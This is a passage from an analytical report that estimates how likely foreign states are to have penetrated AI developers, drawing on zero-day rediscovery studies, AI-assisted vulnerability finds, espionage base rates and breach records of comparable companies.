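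The two best-known figures, an average exploit life of 6.9 years and a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent, do not fit together well. If exploits with that average life had a constant chance of dying, about 13.5 per cent would die in their first year. The difference probably comes partly from the use of medians, which can hide a few years with many deaths. The median for 30-day intervals was zero, even though exploits were dying. The survival analysis also left out exploits that disappeared when a vendor rewrote its code and those whose fate was uncertain. A yearly rate of 6 to 14 per cent represents the data more fairly than 5.7 per cent alone.

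Multiplying the average life by the number of exploits a state adds each year also gives the eventual size of its stockpile, just as multiplying incidence by duration gives prevalence. A group that added 15 exploits a year, roughly BUSBY's pace, and kept each for an average of 6.9 years would eventually hold about 100. But outsiders don't know how many exploits a foreign state adds each year or how long it keeps them.

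### Public bug reports

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for flaws that two or more people had reported independently. The revised edition covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four open-source projects.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
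| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In the original edition, published in July 2017, Herr and colleagues reported higher figures, with independent finders rediscovering 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year and 12.57 per cent of Chrome flaws within 60 days. After criticism from reviewers, they checked the Chrome records by hand and found that they had relied on misleading labels. Google's automated testing system, ClusterFuzz, had generated many of the supposed duplicates, and in other cases one person had reported the same flaw twice.

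Herr, Ablon and colleagues put the Chrome rediscovery rate at 6.2 per cent in slides for that summer's Black Hat security conference. The revised edition, published in October, raised it to 10.8 per cent. Part of the increase came from changes in the sample, but it also shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as a duplicate.

The revised rates may still be too low, because few people report a flaw once a fix is public and projects do not always record those who do. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

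### Why the two studies disagree

Herr and colleagues measured how often two parties report the same flaw to a vendor. Many people search browsers and phone software for rewards, often with similar tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws. RAND measured how often the public finds a flaw that a skilled private team has already turned into an exploit. Such teams may search in different places, and they have no reason to choose flaws that are easy to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, fit this explanation, as 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws in its data had duplicates, compared with 28.1 per cent in the next most severe category.

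The observation periods also differ. In *Taking Stock* the period begins when someone reports a flaw and ends when a fix becomes public, often within weeks. RAND could follow an exploit for more than ten years.

Flashpoint (2017) objected that nobody could check RAND's result because RAND's data were secret, and that the original *Taking Stock* had appeared without its data. It used a third dataset, based on the people Microsoft credits with finding flaws, to show how strongly the rediscovery rate depends on the choice of data. In one case, nine researchers had found the same flaw.

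RAND's figures are the better guide to a state's stockpile, though they come from a single group, BUSBY, that may not resemble China's. They also measure only how often outsiders found and publicly disclosed the same vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's exploits with an adversary's but could not get the data.

A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) provides a small check on rediscovery rates. Herr and colleagues note that attackers had already been caught using one of the five serious flaws in the leak, and the vendor had fixed it. That is a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent, but with only five cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 72 per cent.

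### Why the rate does not give the size

Suppose some software contains F flaws that a capable searcher could find. A state holds S of them, and outsiders find D in a year. If both search independently and at random, they will have about S × D / F flaws in common. Dividing by S or by D gives two different overlap rates:

share of the stockpile that outsiders find = D / F

share of outsiders' finds that the state already holds = S / F

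RAND estimated the first rate. The size of the stockpile cancels out of it, so a state with ten exploits and a state with 10,000 should lose the same percentage of them each year. The second rate does depend on the stockpile's size, but it can only be used to estimate that size as a share of all findable flaws.

| Findable flaws (F) | Stockpile (S) | Found by outsiders in a year (D) | Share of stockpile found | Share of finds already held |
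|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 300 | 6% | 1% |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 6% | 1% |

The rates are identical, although one stockpile is a hundred times larger than the other. An analyst who had counted D could estimate F from the first rate, which is the two-list estimator again. Working out S would also require the second rate, which can't be measured without the state's own list.

Ablon and Bogart point out that a small overlap between the flaws two searchers find may mean either that flaws are plentiful or that each one is very hard to find. A state could keep a large stockpile and easily replenish it if flaws are plentiful, but its stockpile would stay small if they are scarce.

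Real searches are not random. As with overlapping lists of intrusions, shared methods raise the overlap and specialisation lowers it.

The original edition of *Taking Stock* nevertheless combined its rediscovery rates with an outside estimate of the NSA's stockpile. It suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government had kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. In an invented example, a stockpile of 200 flaws and a yearly rediscovery rate of 15 per cent would produce 30 rediscoveries, a third of the total if 90 zero-days were detected that year. At RAND's rate of 5.76 per cent, the same stockpile would produce about 12, or 13 per cent of the total.

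Both results assume that everyone who rediscovers a flaw attacks someone with it and gets caught, but the people in the study's data had reported their flaws to the vendor. If one rediscoverer in ten were an attacker, the 30 cases would fall to three. The revised edition dropped the claim because nobody outside government knows how the flaws the NSA holds differ from those in public databases.

### Zero-days caught in use

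Google's yearly count gives some idea of how many zero-days attackers use. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. They linked at least ten of the 2025 cases to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as in 2024. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 to anyone, and it attributed 18 of those 42 to companies that sell surveillance tools.

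Like any count of public cases, this total depends on detection and disclosure. It leaves out exploits that states are saving for later or have used unnoticed. The total has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, which is compatible with a stable stockpile or with a growing one whose owners have become more careful. Charrier and colleagues suspect that attackers' improved secrecy explains part of a fall in the number of browser attacks they saw, and they think their 14 cases involving edge devices, such as routers and security appliances, are an undercount.

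Attackers can sell or share a zero-day, so its use by two groups doesn't prove rediscovery. In July 2025, a Russian-linked criminal group exploited a flaw that at least one other group was using during the same period. The groups may have found it independently, or one may have sold it to the other. Charrier and colleagues also see signs that Chinese groups share exploits.

Chinese groups may also be acquiring flaws that outsiders are unlikely to find. The intruders behind BRICKSTORM, the backdoor in Mandiant's espionage cases, targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. Anyone with access to a product's private code can search it for flaws that others would probably miss, which would lower the rediscovery rate for the resulting exploits.

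### What AI systems have found

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's search for software flaws using Claude Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI* reports that the early finds included a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and another that had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching it. These examples make the long lifetimes RAND estimated for zero-days more plausible.

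They also show that the number of flaws that can be found depends on who is searching. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after a search with Mythos, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a comparable scan of Firefox 148, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. An estimate of F based on older tools could therefore have been far too low.

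If defenders find many more flaws each year, D rises and exploits should die sooner. If AI searches tripled the yearly chance of death, the average life would fall from 6.9 years to 2.3, and the group that adds 15 exploits a year would eventually hold about 35 instead of about 100. But attackers can also search with AI, and HotHardware reports that Google has confirmed a case in which attackers used a zero-day exploit developed by AI. If a state also tripled its yearly additions, its stockpile would be as large as before. Shorter lives would also give it a reason to use its exploits sooner, before they became worthless.

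So far, flaws have been found much faster than they have been fixed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629. A state that already had an exploit for one of the remaining flaws could probably still use it.

There is some evidence of rediscovery among the new finds. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a security company's critical review, reports that findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670 between September and November, or 4.4 per cent of the 37,966 findings. VulnCheck takes the rise as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while the reports were waiting. That may be true of some of them. In one case, VulnCheck found that another company, AISLE, had provided a fix for an OpenSSL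 flaw well before Anthropic reported it. But Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so part of the jump may reflect when it applied the labels. The ClusterFuzz mistake is another reason not to treat every duplicate as an independent discovery.

The figure most relevant to stockpiles is how many of these flaws attackers already knew. VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45 per cent. It does not say whether the attacks came before or after the flaws became public. If both came before, 0.45 per cent would be a minimum for the share that attackers had known about:

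share known to attackers = share seen in attacks ÷ (chance of use × chance of detection)

If attackers used half of the flaws they knew and someone detected a tenth of those uses, attackers would have known roughly 9 per cent of the 442. If they used only a tenth of the flaws they knew, at the same detection rate, they would have known roughly 45 per cent. Two detected cases are therefore poor evidence that no state already knew of the other 440.

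Companies could improve on this figure by searching their old logs for signs of attack each time a long-hidden flaw becomes public. No company appears to have published results from such a search for the Glasswing flaws, and many would have deleted the logs they would need.

### From a stockpile to a penetration

States very probably hold exploits that nobody else knows about. People sometimes go on to conclude that AI developers have been penetrated, but the argument needs several more steps:

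1. A state holds an exploit for software that an AI developer runs.
2. It uses the exploit against that developer.
3. The exploit works, and the intruder gets past any remaining defences.

Research on stockpiles mainly concerns the first step, that a state has a suitable exploit, which was already easy to accept. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that a state has a suitable exploit, and thinks the chance of a penetration is 40 per cent if it has one and 20 per cent if it does not. The overall chance is then 38 per cent, and proof that the state has the exploit would raise it only to 40 per cent.

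A small stockpile would not be very reassuring either, because intruders often get in without zero-days, as CISA's red team and the group that reached Mythos did.

Zero-days have a larger effect on the probability of detection. Chinese groups favour edge devices, where defenders can see little, so a red team that uses only known flaws may overestimate how often these groups are detected. Google's ten Chinese cases could also involve more than ten victims, since a state can use one exploit against many organisations until someone notices.

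Of the four claims about AI developers, the claim of any access gains a little support, because long-lived exploits give a state many years to try. For current access, an average exploit life of 6.9 years does not mean that intruders stay inside a network for that long, although a state whose exploit still works could return after the company had removed its intruder. BRICKSTORM's operators are interested in technology companies' private code, which makes systematic collection of insights more plausible, but no AI developer is publicly known to be among their victims. Stealing current weights would take much more than a flaw in an edge device.

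## How common spies are among cleared and technical staff

An employee working for a foreign state needs no exploit, because the company has already given him a password. Estimates of how many such employees there are usually start from a base rate, the frequency of spying in a comparable group:

yearly rate = people who began spying ÷ (people with access × years)

If 20 people in a workforce of one million began spying over ten years, the rate would be one per 500,000 person-years. A rate calculated this way from known cases is usually too low.

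### Known American spies

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office, keeps a database of Americans involved in espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes the 209 people in it. Some were never convicted because they defected, died before trial or made a deal with prosecutors. The database leaves out foreign citizens, but it includes people caught before they had passed anything on, and leakers such as Edward Snowden, who gave secrets to journalists.

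Of the 67 people who began in 1990 or later, 37 held a security clearance, 29 did not, and the status of one is unknown. The US government counted about 5.1 million clearance holders in 2013 and 4.2 million in 2015, but its totals for earlier years are patchy. An assumed average of 3 million from 1990 to 2015 gives 78 million person-years:

37 ÷ 78 million = about one known spy per 2 million person-years

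If there were 4 million holders on average, the rate would be one per 2.8 million. Chance alone could have shifted the count of 37 to anywhere from about 26 to 51.

The number of undetected spies could matter far more than either of these uncertainties. Herbig says there are undoubtedly cases that nobody has uncovered or made public. PERSEREC added 36 people to its list after 2008, and some of them had begun spying long before. In 1983, Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez, who became a US government lawyer, and the public learned of it only in 2013.

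### How long they spied

Herbig groups the cases by when each person began.

| Time spent spying | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than one year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| One to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers heartening. Truncation may explain part of the fall, because nobody who began after 2010 could have spied for five years by the end of 2015. Truncation also shortens recorded dwell times.

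The prevalence of spies is the yearly rate multiplied by the average length of a spying career. Assigning zero years to the first row and half a year, three years and ten years to the last three gives an average career of about 2.9 years for the most recent group. At that average, known spies would make up about 1.4 in every million clearance holders, or four people among 3 million.

### Convictions in Europe

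Researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) studied 70 people convicted of espionage in 20 European countries between 2008 and 2024. Russia was behind two-thirds of the cases and China behind six, according to Nordic Defence Sector. Nearly half the cases involved insiders with authorised access to classified information (Holmgren 2026, *Infiltration av säkerhetskänslig verksamhet*).

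These convictions cannot supply a base rate because they depend heavily on where spies are prosecuted. A summary of the study by the website Breached.Company lists 19 convictions in Estonia and eight in Germany. Per person, Estonia's figure is roughly 150 times Germany's. Russia may well recruit more heavily in a small neighbouring country, but Estonia also prosecutes more readily. ICDS's *Russia's Espionage in Estonia* (2019) contrasts the country's 20 convictions since 2009 (a slightly different count) with the very few in larger NATO states, and credits Estonia's laws, expertise and willingness to act. Even in Estonia, the well-known professor Viacheslav Morozov spied for Moscow for 14 years, according to Fitzwilliam's *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* (2024).

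Convictions also undercount the spies investigators find. In an earlier study of publicly known cases, FOI (2022) identified 62 people, of whom courts had convicted 42. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence researcher interviewed for Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, says many countries' laws date from a time when the police almost had to catch a spy in the act. Encrypted messages now make such cases very hard to prove.

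### What opened archives add

Records from the spies' own side give a better count. *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson, 2017) reports that later research in Soviet files and decoded messages identified 541 Soviet agents in the United States between 1940 and 1950. American authorities charged only 43 people as Soviet spies between 1945 and 1965, at most 8 per cent of those agents.

The FBI knew of many more spies than it charged. In 1945 a Soviet courier, Elizabeth Bentley, gave it more than 80 names. Kim Philby, a Soviet spy in British intelligence, then warned Moscow, which suspended its networks before the FBI could catch anyone spying. The 8 per cent figure therefore understates the probability of detection.

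If known cases were also only 8 per cent of the total today, the estimated prevalence among American clearance holders would rise from 1.4 to about 17 per million. This correction is probably too large, because Herbig's list includes people who were never charged.

East Germany's foreign intelligence service left an even fuller record. At a Hoover Institution (2024) workshop, the economist Milan Quentel described an archive covering all of its roughly 8,000 spies. About 1,500 were still active in 1989, most of them in West Germany. If all 1,500 had held jobs there, they would have made up about 5 in every 100,000 of the country's roughly 28 million workers.

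That average includes workers of little interest to East Germany, such as bakers, as well as ministers' secretaries. If half of the spies worked for employers that interested East Germany, and those employers had one million staff between them, the rate there would have been 75 per 100,000, about 14 times the average. Any base rate for AI developers also depends on the choice of comparison group, because their staff are much more attractive targets than the typical clearance holder.

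### The Manhattan Project and AI 2027

The best-known estimate for AI developers comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop. Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of staff with privileged access at the leading American developer are compromised, meaning that they are actively leaking to the rival side as spies or under coercion, and that the share peaks at 1 per cent in 2026. Privileged access means authorised access to more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of secrets from the past month. Dean puts the number of employees with this access at about 1,000 in 2024 and 2,000 through 2026, so a 1 per cent rate would mean about 20 compromised employees.

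In support, Dean says only that 0.5 per cent roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He does not say how many spies he counted or who the 1,000 were.

A rate of 0.5 per cent implies five spies, and historians have identified about that many inside the project. Major and Oleson list the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and George Koval, who entered the Oak Ridge plant. They also list Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who ran a spy ring but did not work on the project. The Rosenbergs' source at the Los Alamos laboratory was Ethel's brother, the machinist David Greenglass. In 2019 historians named another spy there, the technician Oscar Seborer. Several other cases remain disputed.

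But it is doubtful that all five were among the 1,000 most important people. Fuchs certainly was and Hall may have been, but a machinist and a technician probably were not. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, which allows very different rates:

| Spies counted | People counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1,000 most important | 0.5% |
| Fuchs and Hall | 1,000 most important | 0.2% |
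| All five | 130,000 at the peak | 0.004% |

The Manhattan Project is better evidence of how long spies can stay hidden. In 1955 the public knew of only Fuchs and Greenglass. Hall's name came out in the 1990s, and Koval's and Seborer's later.

It is also an unusual case to generalise from. Almost all Soviet agents of that period belonged to the American Communist Party or sympathised with its aims, and the Soviet Union was an American ally for much of that time. China has no comparable ideological following among American engineers. On the other hand, the Soviet services had only 18 professional officers in the United States during the war, and China could presumably devote far more people to AI.

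### The chance of at least one spy

If each of n people has the same independent chance r of being a spy, the chance that at least one of them is a spy is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

For 1,000 people with access, the candidate rates give completely different answers.

| Basis for the rate | Share who are spies | Chance of at least one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Known spies among American clearance holders | 1.4 per million | 0.1% |
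| Illustrative low rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Clearance holders, if 8% of spies are known | 17 per million | 2% |
| East German spies in the West German workforce | 5 per 100,000 | 5% |
| Fuchs and Hall among 1,000 | 0.2% | 86% |
| Dean's starting assumption | 0.5% | 99% |

A rate of 0.5 per cent is 500 times the illustrative low rate, and both are defensible. A spy among AI researchers is unlikely if they resemble ordinary clearance holders, but almost certain if they resemble the senior scientists at Los Alamos. The formula only converts a judgement about which group they resemble into a precise-looking number.

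### Targeted recruitment

Spies tend to cluster in a workforce rather than occur independently. Of the 27 recruits on Herbig's list who began spying after 1990, 11 were recruited by a friend or relative. A third of the convicted spies in the European study worked with others. Quentel found that East German spies recruited by another spy delivered about 30 per cent more information than the rest, which gives an intelligence service a reason to recruit this way.

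For a given average number of spies, clustering lowers the chance of having any, as it does with intrusions that come in bursts. If an organisation with 1,000 staff has one spy on average and spies act alone, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. The chance falls to 18 per cent if they come in groups of five.

Deliberate targeting has the opposite effect. A state that badly wants a source in one company can keep approaching people until somebody agrees, so its chance of recruiting someone depends on the number of approaches and hardly at all on the number of staff. If each approach had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63 per cent after 100 approaches and 99 per cent after 500.

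Repeated approaches also leave evidence. If one in five people who refused an approach reported it, the 99 or so refusals in the first example would produce about 20 reports. A developer that had received no reports would have some reason to doubt that anyone was recruiting its staff on that scale, provided the staff would have recognised the approaches.

Targeting also limits the benefit of restricting access. Dean expects the number of people with privileged access to fall to about 200 in 2027. If 0.5 per cent of staff were spies and the 200 were chosen at random, this would cut the chance of at least one spy having access from 99 to 63 per cent. But the 200 would be the most valuable staff, whom a state would already have tried hardest to recruit. Dean thinks at least one of the 200 would probably be a spy, based partly on a poll of security professionals.

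### How AI developers differ from cleared workforces

Governments investigate people before giving them a clearance, and can consult police and intelligence records that a private company cannot see. It is uncertain how much protection this gives. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Infiltration in central government* (2026), which examined three agencies, warns that the public sector could have a substantial number of undetected cases. According to Holmgren, the auditors found that the agencies seldom held follow-up vetting interviews and paid too little attention to matters such as personal finances.

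High pay should make AI researchers harder to bribe, but money was a motive for only 28 per cent of the Americans who began spying after 1990, and 68 per cent received no payment. Divided loyalties motivated 22 per cent. Pressure on relatives abroad can also turn an employee who had no wish to spy when hired. Røseth says that people in Ukraine have been forced to cooperate because they had family in Russia.

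Staff turnover increases the number of people who could have leaked something. If a developer has 1,000 privileged posts and replaces a fifth of the people in them each year, it will have given 1,800 people access after four years. Former staff can still leak what they remember. Ten of the 62 people on Herbig's list who began spying without a clearance relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see.

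The clearest known case at an AI developer involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. From May 2022 he copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He pasted the material into a note-taking program and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google first noticed suspicious uploads in December 2023, about a year and a half after he began. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

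To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would do so, but they do not have to show that the government recruited the thief. The conviction therefore does not establish whether this was a penetration.

Even if it was, one case isn't enough to estimate the rate precisely. If the leading American developers had employed 10,000 people with sensitive access for five years, one known case in those 50,000 person-years would be a rate of 2 per 100,000 a year, about 40 times the rate of known spies among clearance holders. But the true rate of such discoveries could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 11 per 100,000 a year. Proof that a state was behind the recording device at OpenAI would raise the count to two.

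North Korean IT workers show how badly ordinary hiring checks can fail. They use false or stolen identities to get remote jobs, mainly to earn money for their government, though some also steal data. One American accomplice, Christina Chapman, helped them get work at more than 300 American companies. KnowBe4, a security-training firm, hired one in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. Mandiant's dwell times for such workers show that employers can take months to notice them.

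These cases are counted by company, with no matching total of job applicants or staff, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate per employee. They are also a poor guide to the most sensitive research posts, which often go to people whose colleagues have known them for years. But they make it more plausible that someone using a false identity has worked in a less visible job at an AI developer or one of its suppliers.

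### What one spy could take

The chance that at least one staff member is a spy helps in judging whether spies have had any access and whether they have access now, but not how much they have learned. In the East German archive, the most productive 5 per cent of spies supplied about 60 to 70 per cent of the high-value information.

Spies became more useful when they moved to jobs with better access. East Germany recruited Rainer Rupp as a student and waited about ten years for him to reach NATO headquarters, where he became one of its best sources. But Quentel found that among economic spies, those recruited as students delivered worse information than those recruited later. A state that wants algorithmic insights may therefore do better to approach researchers who already have the right jobs, and hiring checks would not catch them.

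One well-placed researcher could be enough to collect insights systematically. Dean counts a leak as serious if it reaches 1 kilobyte of a developer's most important secrets in a month, an amount a person could memorise. For model weights, he assumes 2 terabytes. These figures differ by a factor of two billion, though he describes the difference as about a million times. Because weights are so much larger, a spy on the staff makes the theft of current weights only somewhat more likely.

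### Nationality as a proxy

A company would miss many spies by watching only people born abroad. Because the base rate is so uncertain, people look for a visible group with a higher one, and they usually choose by nationality. But an earlier PERSEREC study found that 65 per cent of American spies were native-born, according to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. The study counted only American citizens, so it can't be used to estimate how often foreign nationals spy. In one of Herbig's cases, Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old American defence contractor with a top-secret clearance, passed secrets to a Chinese graduate student with whom he was having an affair.

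Even a large difference in the rate of spying between groups would be little help in judging an individual. Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 researchers came from one country, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of being a spy, ten times the 0.01 per cent chance for their colleagues. The expected number of spies among the 300 would be 0.3, so a company that treated all of them as suspects would most likely be wrong about every one.

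Governments have made this mistake on a large scale. In 1942 the US Army began removing more than 120,000 Japanese Americans from their homes, mostly on the West Coast. Major and Oleson name only one wartime agent for Japan in the United States, Velvalee Dickinson, who owned a doll shop in New York and was not of Japanese descent. In January 2021 US prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with concealing ties to China. They dropped the case a year later.

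Suspicion of one group also distorts the measured base rate. If investigators examine one nationality five times as closely as another, they may find up to five times as many of its spies even when both groups spy equally often. The resulting figures will seem to justify the extra scrutiny.

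## Reference classes: what happened to comparable targets

Estimates of the chance of a spy among 1,000 AI researchers differ greatly depending on whether the researchers resemble clearance holders or Manhattan Project scientists. Comparing whole companies raises the same problem. A reference class is a set of comparable cases whose record an analyst uses to estimate the probability of an event in a new case. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how we classify it. He argues that this affects subjective probabilities as well as observed frequencies, so experts who give personal estimates face the problem too.

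An AI developer can be classed as a software company, a holder of strategic technology, a young company or a customer of large cloud services. States have repeatedly broken into the biggest software companies, which suggests a high rate of compromise. But when Chinese hackers stole email from Microsoft's cloud in 2023, they reached 22 organisations out of a huge number of customers, which suggests a tiny rate for cloud customers.

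Narrowing the reference class soon leaves few cases, because there are only about five leading AI developers and states have probably been strongly interested in them for only a few years. *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that narrowing a class until it has a single member is inconsistent, because the class then loses the generality that made it useful.

### Choosing the companies before counting

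Someone asked to name comparable targets will probably think of RSA (login tokens), SolarWinds (network-management software) or F5 (equipment that directs network traffic). Outsiders know all three largely because states broke into them. Nearly every company on a list compiled this way will have been penetrated, whatever the true rate among comparable companies.

To avoid this, the analyst should choose the class by a criterion that has nothing to do with breaches, and only then look up what happened to each member. Companies with no known breach must stay in the class.

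The reference class in the table below is the twelve American technology companies with the highest stock-market value at the end of 2009, excluding payment companies and telephone carriers. A case counts if it became public between 2010 and 2025, someone entered the company's own systems, and the company or a government confirmed the entry and linked it to a state. SolarWinds and F5 were too small to be in the class, but RSA is included because EMC, which is in the class, owned it at the time.

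| Company | Known state intrusion | How long it lasted | Who found it | What the intruders took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | SolarWinds campaign (2020), customers' email (2023), executives' email (2023–24) | About a month for customers' email, seven weeks for executives' | US State Department (customers' email), Microsoft (executives') | Government and company email; they also viewed source code |
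| Google | Operation Aurora (announced 2010) | Unclear | Google | Intellectual property, reportedly including source code |
| Apple | None confirmed | | | |
| IBM | None confirmed, one reported | | | |
| Cisco | SolarWinds campaign (2020) | Up to nine months | Cisco, after a public warning | Nothing known |
| Oracle | None known | | | |
| HP | Email of its successor HPE (2023) | About seven months | Someone outside HPE | Email of a small share of staff |
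| Intel | None confirmed | | | |
| Qualcomm | None known | | | |
| Amazon | None known | | | |
| EMC | Its subsidiary RSA (2011) | Probably days or weeks | RSA | Data behind its login tokens |
| Texas Instruments | None known | | | |

The SolarWinds campaign accounts for one of Microsoft's entries and the only one for Cisco. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, described it in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Russian intelligence altered the system that assembles SolarWinds' software, so that a routine update carried a backdoor to 18,000 organisations. The intruders then chose more than 200 of them to enter and controlled each attack by hand. According to Nevo, they went undetected for about 14 months, until the security company FireEye noticed suspicious activity. They must have spent much of that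 time inside SolarWinds itself, since customers began receiving the altered update only in March 2020.

Several entries depend on judgement. The press reported in 2018 that Chinese hackers had entered IBM, but IBM said it had no evidence that they had compromised sensitive company data. Intel installed the altered SolarWinds update, though no public evidence shows that anyone used the backdoor there. Hackers got into Apple in 2013, but nobody has officially linked them to a state. At Cisco the malware reached only a small number of laboratory machines, yet this entry counts as much as the theft of Google's intellectual property, even though we learn much less from it.

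### From a count to an annual rate

Five of the twelve companies have a confirmed case over 16 years. To turn this into an annual rate, suppose that publicly known penetrations happen to each company at a constant rate λ. The chance that a company has none in t years is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to the share of companies with none, which is 1 − k/n when k out of n have at least one, gives:

λ = −ln(1 − k/n) / t

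Here λ is −ln(1 − 5/12) ÷ 16, or about 3.4 per cent a year. Dividing five by the 192 company-years would give only 2.6 per cent, because it would ignore repeat cases such as Microsoft's. The formula gives an infinite rate for a list of famous victims, because every company on it has a known case.

Twelve companies are a small sample. The exact 95 per cent interval for a share of 5 out of 12 runs from 15 to 72 per cent, which the formula converts to annual rates of 1.0 to 8.0 per cent. Counting IBM and Intel as well would raise the central estimate to 5.5 per cent. Starting the count in 2011 with the same companies would exclude Google's case and lower the estimate to 2.7 per cent.

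The uncertainty is wider than the interval because the cases are not independent. Russian foreign intelligence ran the campaign that reached Microsoft and Cisco and later read email at Microsoft and HPE, so one service's decisions affected three of the five companies.

If five AI developers had each faced a 3.4 per cent annual chance of a publicly known penetration for four years, the chance of at least one among them would be 49 per cent. None has been confirmed so far, which is about as likely as not at that rate.

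### How the answer changes with the class

Other classes give quite different central estimates.

| Reference class | Companies with a known penetration | Period | Annual rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve valuable US technology companies | 5 of 12 | 16 years | 3.4% | 1.0–8.0% |
| Three largest US mobile carriers | 2 of 3 | 16 years | 6.9% | 0.6–30% |
| Four leaders in the chip supply chain | 1 of 4, disputed | 16 years | 1.8% | 0.04–10% |
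| Nine valuable US start-ups | 0 of 9 | 10 years | 0% | 0–4.1% |

The carriers are AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group, broke into the first two, while T-Mobile said it had stopped the intruders. Carriers are compared with AI developers here only because of that campaign, so hindsight probably makes this rate too high.

The start-ups are nine companies that investors valued at $9 billion or more at the end of 2015, including Uber, Airbnb, Palantir and SpaceX. No state penetration of any of them appears to have become public in the following ten years. The companies resemble AI developers in age and speed of growth, but a state would have had little reason to steal from some of them, such as the office-rental company WeWork.

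The chip companies are the largest in design software (Synopsys), lithography machines (ASML), contract manufacturing (TSMC) and graphics processors (Nvidia). ASML is the disputed case. The press linked a 2015 intrusion there to China, which ASML did not confirm, and in 2025 a Dutch court convicted a former employee of passing chip information to Russia. The count is zero if ASML is excluded. Adding a fifth category, chips for cars, would probably bring in NXP, whose network Chinese hackers were reportedly inside from late 2017 to early 2020, and the rate would then be 3.2 per cent. An analyst who already knew about NXP could find plausible reasons to add that category.

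The choice of reference class can move the central estimate from zero to 7 per cent a year, before any adjustment for undetected cases. The samples are small and their intervals overlap, so the classes' true rates may not differ.

### Cases that test the counting rule

The rule also has to define entry. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former executive of an Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Swan, Haberman and colleagues, in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*). He admitted an affair and resigned on 12 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026). Nvidia says such customers receive ordinary business information and no trade secrets,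 and NDTV Profit's *Love, Sex Aur Dhokha* notes that nobody has publicly and independently established the claims. Even if they are true, the case would be collection through a personal relationship and not a penetration, because nobody has reported that she entered Nvidia's systems.

The Los Angeles Times article is mainly about Igor D'iu, a Russian whom prosecutors accuse of working for his government against a Californian defence-technology company. Constantin identifies the targets as Palantir staff. D'iu allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens in a coffee shop and left his own laptop near the office so that others could use it remotely to try to collect information. If the allegations are true, Russia obtained pictures of the company's work without necessarily getting into its network. The case falls outside the start-up count anyway, because it became public in 2026.

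For AI developers themselves, the estimated rate depends heavily on what counts as a case. With no case among five developers in four years, the estimate is zero. If a court found that a state was behind the OpenAI recording device, and the analyst counted a bugged room as entry, the rate would be 5.6 per cent a year. Also treating the Google engineer Linwei Ding as a state's agent would raise it to 12.8 per cent.

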